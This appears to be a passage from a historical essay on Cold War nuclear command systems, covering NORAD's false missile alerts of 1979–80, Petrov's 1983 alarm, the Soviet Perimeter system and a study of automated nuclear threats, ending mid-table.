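Selective release is permission to use particular nuclear weapons without executing the whole war plan. Deciding on a request for it requires judgements that an all-out response does not, including whether the target is worth the risk of a larger war. Senior commands then spent time reformatting each decision. That time was easier to save than the time spent on judgement, because a common message format might have removed most of it.

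Wainstein and colleagues do not report how many minutes any of these steps took. People may work faster in a real war than in an exercise, though some of the circuits and headquarters would be gone. In late 1969 a government study of nuclear options concluded that the HIGH HEELS exercise series had repeatedly shown that masses of messages and reports quickly overwhelmed the command structure. Commanders had designed many of those reports for managing a crisis or for ideal conditions. Automating the reports would have let each headquarters send more of them, but people would still have had to read them.

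### Standard computers and a network

In December 1971 the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, had the WWMCCS directive rewritten. Commanders had designed their systems mainly for their own missions. The new version required those systems to meet the needs of the national authorities first, and it made the chairman responsible for the whole system.

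The Pentagon was also replacing the commands' assorted machines with standard Honeywell computers, which NORAD had to use for its new warning system. Standard machines make it easier to share programs and train operators, but commands can still want different information, as Tactical Air Command had shown when it rewrote nearly everything it received from 473L.

*The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (Pearson, 2000) describes how quickly the effort at central control weakened. In early 1974 the council that oversaw WWMCCS chose IBM to draw up a plan for the whole system, with alternatives for 1980, 1985 and 1995. Until then nobody had specified exactly what the system included. But in January 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger had downgraded the office that would supervise this work, and the services then downgraded their own communications posts. The services also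 kept control of the budgets, so improvements to WWMCCS had to compete with weapons for the same money. One Air Force official remarked that most people could see the need for a new bomber more easily than for a better way of sending low-frequency signals.

The network meant to link the standard computers began as a three-site prototype. The Joint Chiefs asked to expand it to six sites to make a series of tests more realistic. The new sites included Fort Ritchie and the headquarters of the Military Airlift Command. According to the memorandum approving the expansion, nobody had defined the network's requirements well. Under the same memorandum, the Defense Communications Agency had to write a "concept of failure" plan for what to do if the network proved unreliable.

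That was a sensible precaution, because a task that needs every site is more likely to fail as sites are added. As an illustration, if each site works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three will all be working 73 per cent of the time and six only 53 per cent. A staff that relied on the network for an urgent plan would need another way to get the data, and people who still knew how to use it.

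By the late 1970s so many parts of WWMCCS had failed that the Pentagon brought in about 30 academics, among them anthropologists, sociologists and mathematicians, to discuss how to improve it. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called for major changes in how the Pentagon managed the system's computers. Pearson finds that officials had trouble even agreeing on what an effective system would be. Everyone wanted it to be "survivable", for example, but people disagreed about which parts needed to work during a nuclear war and which only in peacetime.

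### Little improvement for the cost

This disagreement also makes it harder to test the conclusion of Wainstein and colleagues that even successful systems often brought little for their cost, and that only marginal improvements seemed feasible. They had good access to official records, but those records contain few measurements of what a system let a commander do that he could not do before. The costs were uncertain too. One study for the Joint Chiefs put the cost of WWMCCS at 2 to 10 per cent of the 1974 defence budget, depending on which expenses it counted.

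The verdict also depends on what the systems were for. Wainstein and colleagues were thinking mainly of nuclear war, and they observed that no amount of spending seemed to make command after an attack more certain. By that standard 473L achieved almost nothing, but it was probably worth having for organising airlifts and following the war in Vietnam.

Sturm quotes an officer who defended the developers. He said that designing a system took longer than most officers stayed in their posts, and that each new group brought its own ideas. Meanwhile, budgets, policies and military missions changed and technical problems appeared, so the original concept gradually eroded. Wainstein and colleagues partly agree. Computers were improving so fast, and took so long to buy, that some systems were nearly obsolete before they entered service.

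The defence is better as an explanation of why the L-3055 failed than as a justification for building it. The 1410's programmers faced the same turnover of officers and changes of mission, but they coped by finishing most programs while they were still needed. Their task was also easier, since nobody expected a leased computer in the Pentagon basement to keep working after a nuclear attack.

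## False missile warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

NORAD's new computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, went into service in September 1979. Over the next nine months, equipment there sent four false reports of a Soviet missile attack to other American headquarters. Officers recognised each one as false within minutes, but twice SAC's bomber crews had started their engines before the alarm ended.

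### Sensors, displays and conferences

By the late 1970s NORAD received data from all the infrared satellites and radars that watched for missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, explain that three other command posts received data directly from the satellites and from the Pave Paws radar, which watched for missiles from submarines. These posts were SAC's headquarters at Offutt, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate at Fort Ritchie. Data from the BMEWS radars in the north went only to NORAD.

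NORAD's computers analysed all the sensor data and automatically sent the results to the other three posts. For a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. For an attack by intercontinental missiles, he could check NORAD's count against the satellites but not the radars.

The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up fires, gas explosions and reflected sunlight. When officers had to judge a report, the command posts held a missile display conference by telephone. From January 1979 to June 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences, almost seven a day. They held another 147, about two a week, on possible threats to North America.

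If doubt remained, the next step was a threat assessment conference. It brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces, such as preparing command aircraft for take-off. There were four of these conferences in the same 18 months. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have included the President, but nobody had ever called one.

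William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined several of these calls. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes one in which it took seven minutes to trace an alarm to a computer mistake at a radar. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, Odom heard that another radar had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile was about to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that included the Secretary of Defense, but held back.

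### The 427M computers

NORAD had begun the 427M computer programme in December 1968 because its older machines could not handle the growing flow of data from space. Pearson recounts that Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved it on condition that NORAD use the standard Honeywell computers of WWMCCS, the worldwide command system. These were essentially business machines, with software that processed jobs in batches instead of in real time. Programmers had to modify much of the software, and NORAD bought additional computers and switching equipment. These changes raised the cost and added parts that could fail.

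One part of 427M handled warning data, another tracked objects in space, and a third carried messages between NORAD and other headquarters. By 1977 the warning part alone had 49 outstanding requests for program changes that NORAD considered essential. In 1978 the General Accounting Office recommended that NORAD be allowed to use other computers. NORAD asked for an exemption to do so, and the Pentagon refused. In September 1979 NORAD declared that 427M had reached "equivalent operational capability", a new standard that, according to Pearson, meant performing no better than the 1960s system.

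The lack of a separate computer for testing was a more direct cause of the false alarms than any fault in the Honeywell computers, which nobody showed to be responsible. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that NORAD had asked for a test computer and been told there was no money. NORAD therefore tested software on equipment connected to the system that was watching for missiles.

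### A test scenario on the live display

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The most useful account is a top-secret memo to Carter from Defense Secretary Harold Brown, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded with a cover note. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Because somebody had designed the simulation to look like a complete attack, the warning was more realistic than the moon alarm of 1960, which had no predicted points of impact.

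Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally, and their direct lines showed no launches. NORAD's staff noticed the contradiction after about a minute and called sensor sites, none of which had detected a missile. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's duty officer had convened a threat assessment conference.

Brown wrote that the conference settled the matter less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data flowed for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to declare there was no attack. The two accounts may refer to different decisions. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but this contradicts both accounts and is almost certainly a mistake.

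In those few minutes, ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him aboard. Air traffic controllers told airliners to be ready to land. Pearson writes that the first simulated missile was due to explode after about five minutes. If so, officers who doubted the warning within one minute still needed the missile's whole flight time to dismiss it formally.

Accounts disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. Pearson writes that bomber crews stood by and the Minuteman missiles went on low-level alert. Kimball (2019) says bombers and missiles were on "full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to sound reassuring, but he was writing secretly to a President who could check, so his account is probably right.

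NORAD was running test software on its 427M computer system when a simulated attack crossed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual but mistaken explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by accident.

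The best-known detail is a 3 a.m. telephone call, which sources date differently. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in 1996 that Odom had woken Brzezinski to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, and UPI (2019) also puts that day's alarm at 3 a.m. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, since that alarm began at about 2.25 a.m. in Washington, but Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which were part of the November incident. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's account, and one of them may have merged the two nights.

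Brown told Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that test data passed as real twice more within four months. On 5 March a new radar's computer processed a simulated missile as a real one. The next day an operator in Australia followed a wrong instruction and set a switch that sent out test data as genuine.

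A general supervised both tests, and for the second the command posts had 72 hours' notice and an open voice line. Staff at the command posts recognised both errors at once. Brown's rule had failed to keep test data out of the system, but it had prepared people for what to expect.

### Missiles in twos

The next fault, which was unrelated to tests, occurred on 28 May 1980. A display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time one at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. Only NORAD's engineers reacted, by starting to look for the cause.

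It came back on 3 June and lasted half an hour. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes what the displays showed, and *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper by Captain Victor Budura, gives clock times. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) compares these with the senators' report. The sources differ on some points, but this is the likely sequence in Washington time:

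| Time | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2.27 | – | SAC sends alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2.29 | SAC: clear | Crews soon shut down engines but stay on board |
| 2.31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | – |
| 2.37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | – |
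| 2.39 | Pentagon, soon after: 220 intercontinental missiles, all already landed | Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 2.40 | – | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2.49 | – | Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2.51 | – | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.54 | – | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 2.57 | – | Conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

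Officers told Hart and Goldwater that they disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different headquarters saw different numbers. One display showed 220 missiles as having already landed, which was also easy to test because a real strike of that size would probably have killed the people reading it.

It is harder to explain why the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false. Hart and Goldwater say he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically triggered protective measures, and the Pacific aircraft took off as a result and stayed up for several hours. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the President's aircraft had already taxied out to take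 off when an officer in the Pentagon ordered it to hold.

NORAD then installed a program to catch the error and ran the computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the program failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. Two minutes later, SAC's crews were again on their way to start their engines, and the Pentagon had called a missile display conference. After three and a half minutes, NORAD reported that there was no attack. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), nobody called a threat assessment conference this time, and the President's aircraft stayed where it was. SAC still continued its alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

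### How one component reached several headquarters

The fault was in a small computer that turned NORAD's warning data into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, it constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a failing 46-cent chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

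In the common four-bit code for decimal digits, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit could turn "000" missiles into "200". The explanation is probably right, but it does not account for the six missiles of 6 June or the 9,000 of 28 May, because 6 (0110) and 9 (1001) each differ from 0 by two bits. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

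NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false missiles. Its officers had no display of what their equipment was sending out. When SAC called about the 200 missiles, they could say that NORAD's sensors had detected nothing, but they could not see the message that had alarmed SAC.

In both years, automation spread an error to several headquarters within seconds, and people then took minutes to agree that it was an error. They spent most of that time on telephone calls, conferences and formal assessments.

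### The repairs

NORAD's simplest repair was to change the test message to give only the state of the line. It no longer contained missile counts, so a wrong digit could not look like an attack. NORAD also added a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out.

Engineers also added checks on message content. The simplest is a parity bit, which the sender sets so that the total number of ones is even. If 0000 goes out with a parity bit of 0 and arrives as 0010, the number of ones is odd, and the receiver can detect the error. Two wrong bits would cancel out, so NORAD also used a cyclic redundancy check, in which both ends do a kind of division on the whole message and compare the remainders. Either check has to be calculated before the message reaches the component that might fail, because a check calculated afterwards would confirm that the wrong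 message had arrived intact. NORAD therefore also wrote programs to follow each message through every stage of its preparation.

NORAD temporarily switched to its backup computer, which used different hardware and software but lacked several displays that helped officers assess an attack. All the command posts involved in warning also kept voice circuits open continuously so that they could identify a false display quickly.

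The separate test facility, which NORAD had been unable to afford before November, cost $16 million. The Pentagon approved it in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The facility began limited work in September 1980.

The change at SAC affected response time most. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, which is why he alerted them on 6 June even though the same fault had misled SAC three days earlier. Under the new procedure, he would first compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data. According to Budura's paper, SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning, or a satellite or Pave Paws reported a launch directly. The Joint Chiefs' staff went over the interim rules with the commands in a conference call on 13 June, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980),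 but the text of the rules is still secret.

The extra delay was probably small in most cases. In a real submarine attack, the direct displays would satisfy the rule almost at once, so the officer would lose only the time it takes to look at a second screen. If the lines to those displays were down, he would have to wait for NORAD. On 6 June, the crews would then have started 90 seconds later, about a tenth of a 14-minute missile flight. On 3 June, NORAD first answered by telephone almost immediately, but its formal answer took 29 minutes, which would have been far too long.

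### How much credit the safeguards deserve

Brown took reassurance from the November false alarm, telling Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way" and that its design let human judgement override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June the "total system worked properly" because people had judged the false data correctly. After the June alarms, Brown wrote that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, but he still promised Carter, in a memo that Time quotes, that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

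Critics reply that the officers were lucky in the errors they faced and in when those errors occurred. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argued that the same false warnings could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, complained in November 1979 of a disturbing "complacency" about false alerts. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* adds that having people in the loop guaranteed little, because they had direct sensor data showing no attack and still spent half an hour following procedures.

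The claim that the errors were implausible fits June 1980 much better than November 1979. Officers gave three reasons for doubting the June displays, but two of them, the odd numbers and the disagreement between headquarters, would not have helped them recognize a well-designed test scenario like the one in November. They rejected the November warning within minutes because the satellites and radars showed nothing. This is good evidence that the direct sensor lines were worth having, and that officers used them even when the computer displayed a plausible attack.

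Neither year tested what would happen if a false display appeared while the sensors were detecting real missiles. In March 1980 the sensors did detect missiles, but there was no false display at the time. The Soviet Union had launched them from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the predicted landing area of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference call ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had landed in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the call began.

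Such a coincidence would be rare in peacetime. If each of the 147 possibly threatening detections also took five minutes to resolve, officers spent about 735 minutes of the 18 months dealing with them, so a false display arriving at random would overlap with a real detection roughly once in a thousand cases. An overlap would be more likely in a crisis, when Soviet forces might be moving or exercising. Officers would also have more reason then to believe what they saw.

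In June, Brown himself raised the opposite danger, that people who have seen several false alarms may dismiss a real one. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that many officers took the June alarm less seriously than the one in November. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data, and left the question open.

The precautions could also alarm the Soviet Union. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter on 14 November 1979 that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign, and Washington sent a sharp reply. But when journalists asked a defence official in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert, he could not rule it out and said he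 hoped the Soviet Union had "as secure a system as we do".

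## Soviet missile warning and the Perimeter launch system

On 13 January 1978, almost two years before NORAD's test scenario appeared on its live display, a Soviet warning radar in the Far East falsely reported a missile attack from China. The site's commander had run the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting senior Communist Party official how it worked, and had not told his superiors. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff in Moscow. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the episode and warns that there are almost no documents on such events. Most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

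That is also true of the satellite alarm of September 1983, when the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. The evidence is even thinner for Perimeter, a system for launching Soviet missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet military formally accepted its missile-warning satellite system, Oko, in December 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says it was not fully ready. Like their American counterparts, the satellites had infrared sensors, and computers on the ground determined whether a signal came from a missile. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the designers took particular pride in leaving this assessment to computers. Operators could also watch the picture from the satellite.

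The satellites were meant to give leaders more warning time. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) wrote that Soviet radars might give as much as 15 minutes' warning, and that the satellites might extend this to 30. Podvig later wrote that the satellites could not increase the time available for a decision. These claims can both be right if leaders wanted radar to confirm an attack before they acted, because they would learn of the attack sooner but still have to wait for the radar.

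Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in the satellite command centre south of Moscow and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, and then three more. The warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

Petrov said that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system reported it. A long series of checks greatly reduces false alarms only if the checks fail independently. If three independent checks each let through one false target in ten, only one in a thousand will pass all three. But the Oko checks presumably all used data from the same satellite, so a reflection bright enough to pass one might pass the rest. Radar could have provided an independent check, but it could not yet have detected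 missiles that had just left the United States.

The wording on the screen also hid some of the uncertainty. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the screen displayed a launch warning when the satellite had measured only a flash. Displaying "flash" instead would have left the interpretation to the officer, though he would have needed more time.

The crew tested the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the people watching the satellite picture saw no missiles. Petrov also thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and that an attack without a preceding crisis was unlikely even in that tense autumn. He knew the system was new and had raised false alarms before. As deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, he spent most of his time adjusting Oko's software, so he was unusually well placed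 to judge it. The strength of the alert made him more suspicious, because he doubted a target could have passed every check in those conditions.

Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. Thirty years later he said he had put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50, and had felt relief only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. He was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook.

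An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues suggest that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. They call this a guess, because they did not know whether there were high clouds over Montana that day. But it fits well with the Soviet Union's apparent decision in 1984 to assign a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from another angle, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

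### What Petrov's report could have started

Petrov called headquarters and gave his expert judgement that the alarm was false. He could not have hidden the alarm, because the computer had already sent it up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. In the popular version of the story, however, he saved the world by keeping the warning from his superiors. The BBC article says that he decided not to report the missiles and that Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation, but it also describes his call to headquarters.

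Three levels of command were above his centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. In the procedure Podvig describes, the General Staff's duty officer would have set up a conference call with the country's political and military leaders. If they agreed that an attack might be under way, they would have sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one. The leaders would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to launch.

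The Soviet Union planned to ride out an attack, as a government commission had recommended in the late 1960s. It expected enough missiles to survive in hardened silos, and its radars were too close to home to allow a considered decision to launch on warning. Podvig concludes that the most serious likely result of the 1983 alarm was a preliminary command, and that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

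There is some reason to doubt Podvig's account. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews in which former officials described a growing emphasis on launch on warning. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed it, and Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, wrote in 2000 that the launch arrangements of 1983 were unclear. Still, Podvig's account of the procedure is the most detailed, and none of the known false alarms led to a preliminary command. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but a launch would also have required bad decisions by several other people.

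### How Perimeter was meant to work

If leaders wait for explosions before they order a launch, the first explosions may kill them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to address this problem. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of perfecting the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) calls "partially automatic". Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

Podvig and Horowitz and colleagues describe roughly this sequence:

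1. In a crisis, the leaders activate the system. According to Podvig, the preliminary command does this by authorising a reserve command post to issue a launch order if further conditions are met.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff.
4. If it cannot, launch authority passes to duty officers in a protected bunker.
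5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missile silos.

The accounts disagree about when a delay of between 15 minutes and an hour applies. Horowitz and colleagues place it before the transfer of authority, giving surviving leaders time to stop the transfer. In a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the delay applies only if the line to the General Staff still works, and the system shuts down if no further signs of attack appear. If the line is dead, authority passes to the bunker immediately, leaving no time to repair the line.

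The command rockets resembled the emergency rockets that SAC had used since 1963, but the American ones broadcast to bomber crews, who still had to carry out the order. The Soviet rockets could send the order directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that on 13 November 1984 a rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about 40 minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. If this was typical, Perimeter was slow by the standards of launch on warning, but speed matters much less once the enemy's warheads have landed.

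The direct link bypassed people in headquarters who could sometimes recognise a mistake. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault caused about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces to receive an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, and the others realised the order was an error. This was not a launch order, but the incident shows the kind of check that Perimeter removed.

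### Crewed or fully automatic

Perimeter's nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests that a machine could start retaliation by itself. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer at the Brookings Institution, publicized that idea in the New York Times in October 1993. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

Burr and Savranskaya published interviews from a study that a Pentagon contractor completed in 1995. In one, General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Horowitz and colleagues, using the same interviews, count him and Viktor Surikov, another interviewee, among those who said that the dead hand never became operational. Burr and Savranskaya write that several others said the automatic trigger was in place, for use only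 in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues find the accounts of an active system ambiguous about how automated it was.

These men were recalling secret work years later, and may have used the same name for different things. A witness could truthfully say that the rockets were operational and the sensors automatic without meaning that the system could launch missiles without a person. Vitalii Kataev's account of what the leadership knew deserves more weight than most, because he advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009), his papers include official documents and notes he took at the time.

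The best written evidence on whether Perimeter was fully automated is an internal Central Committee document from 1985. In it, Oleg Belyakov, head of the committee's military industry department, complained that nobody had given enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Under the proposal, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis and notify the adversary. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), which published the document, concludes that the Soviet Union never built this system and that Perimeter was only a means of communication. Belyakov was still asking for full automation in the year Perimeter entered service, so Perimeter almost certainly did not provide it.

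The document does not show how much freedom the officers in the bunker had, and Podvig says this is unknown. He concludes, however, that somebody would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch. Danilevich gives the only direct explanation for rejecting full automation. It is plausible because Soviet officers knew how often their warning equipment failed.

### Whether Perimeter let leaders wait

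According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who believes that an attack will destroy his ability to respond has a strong reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. If he trusts that his forces will retaliate even if he is killed, he can wait to see whether the warning is real.

The size of the effect depends on how much Perimeter improved the chance of retaliation. Let q be the probability that a warning is real, and s the chance that the country can still retaliate if its leader waits. Suppose he considers losing the ability to retaliate exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. He will then launch at once only if

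q × (1 − s) > 1 − q

which means that q must be greater than 1 / (2 − s). If he gives retaliation a 20 per cent chance, he will launch once he is 56 per cent sure of the attack. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 per cent, he will wait until he is 91 per cent sure. Most leaders would surely consider a mistaken war worse than a failure to retaliate, which makes both thresholds higher, but a more reliable second strike still favours waiting.

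The reasoning is sound, and it addresses a real Soviet weakness, which was that anyone who could order a launch was less likely to survive an attack than the missiles were. This automation would give the Soviet leader more time by making a fast decision unnecessary, whereas the American systems of the 1950s were meant to help people act faster.

There is little evidence that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient. The policy of waiting for explosions before retaliating was more than a decade older than Perimeter, which was not yet on duty during the 1983 alarm. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was also preparing to launch missiles while an attack was still arriving, instead of after it had ended. Leaders may still have been more patient than they would have been without Perimeter, but the known changes in policy were toward launching sooner.

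Secrecy did not weaken this effect, since only Soviet leaders needed to know about the system. But it meant that Perimeter could not deter an American attack on Moscow. An American planner who knew nothing of Perimeter might have thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, when doing so could have triggered a launch. Belyakov's proposal to notify the adversary would have addressed this problem.

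False activation was a more serious danger. Podvig notes that leaders could send a preliminary command fairly readily, because it was not a launch order. Once Perimeter was in service, a false alarm like the one in 1983 could therefore have met its first condition. A single accidental nuclear explosion near the General Staff's command post might have met the other two, a detected explosion and a lost connection.

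The bunker crew would then have been the last safeguard. According to an account quoted in IEEE Spectrum, the decision might have fallen to a minister sent there during the crisis or to a 25-year-old junior officer. A junior officer who doubted the system might have had nobody to ask. Either man would have had to decide from the sensor readings and a dead telephone line, without Petrov's chance to wait 23 minutes to see whether anything exploded.

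In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, says that Russia automated because it does not trust its people to carry out a nuclear order. The direct link to the silos fits this view, and a planner who remembered how many command centres ignored the mistaken alert order of the 1970s might have agreed. But the link would also have been useful if the intermediate headquarters were destroyed, and leaders who distrusted their officers that much had little reason to station any in the bunker.

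### When states might automate further

Generalising from cases like Perimeter, Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to accept riskier automation the more it fears that it could not retaliate after a first strike. A state with secure forces could still retaliate if it missed the first signs of an attack, so it has little reason to accept more false alarms in return for speed. An insecure state could lose its whole deterrent if it missed an attack. They cite Chinese officials, who worry more that their warning systems will miss an attack than that they will report a false one.

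They offer this as a tendency and do not test it statistically. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so its case fits only if insecurity includes fear for the leaders and their communications. Soviet officials did feel insecure. Burr and Savranskaya report that nearly all the Soviet interviewees believed the United States was preparing for a first strike.

That fear could also distort the data given to a computer. The KGB had a program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", which compared American and Soviet strength. It was supposed to tell leaders when they would have to strike first to prevent decisive American superiority. Horowitz and colleagues write that intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' suspicions, which the results then reinforced. Leaders reading VRYAN's estimates had no direct check on American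 intentions, whereas Petrov could compare the computer's warning with a picture from the satellite.

Horowitz and colleagues doubt that newer methods would solve this problem. A machine-learning system would have no examples of a pre-emptive nuclear attack to learn from, so at best it could report that an adversary was behaving unusually. They are more hopeful about automation that helps people sort data or protects communications, because it can give leaders more time to judge a warning.

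A state might also automate its launch system to frighten an opponent. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, and a government could try to do the same by handing the launch decision to a computer. But an opponent cannot easily inspect software, so the government may find it hard to prove that the threat is real.

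### Automated threats in an experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether such a threat would work if the other side believed it. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In the automated version, artificial intelligence would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

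The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version of the nuclear threat. The automated threat raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the threat that left the decision to Putin. Of those who read the automated threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. The wording probably contributed to these differences, because the automated threat stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

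Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, involved 117 members of the British Parliament. Each read all three versions, with the two nuclear threats in random order.

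| Average answer from MPs | No explicit nuclear threat | Nuclear threat without automation | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
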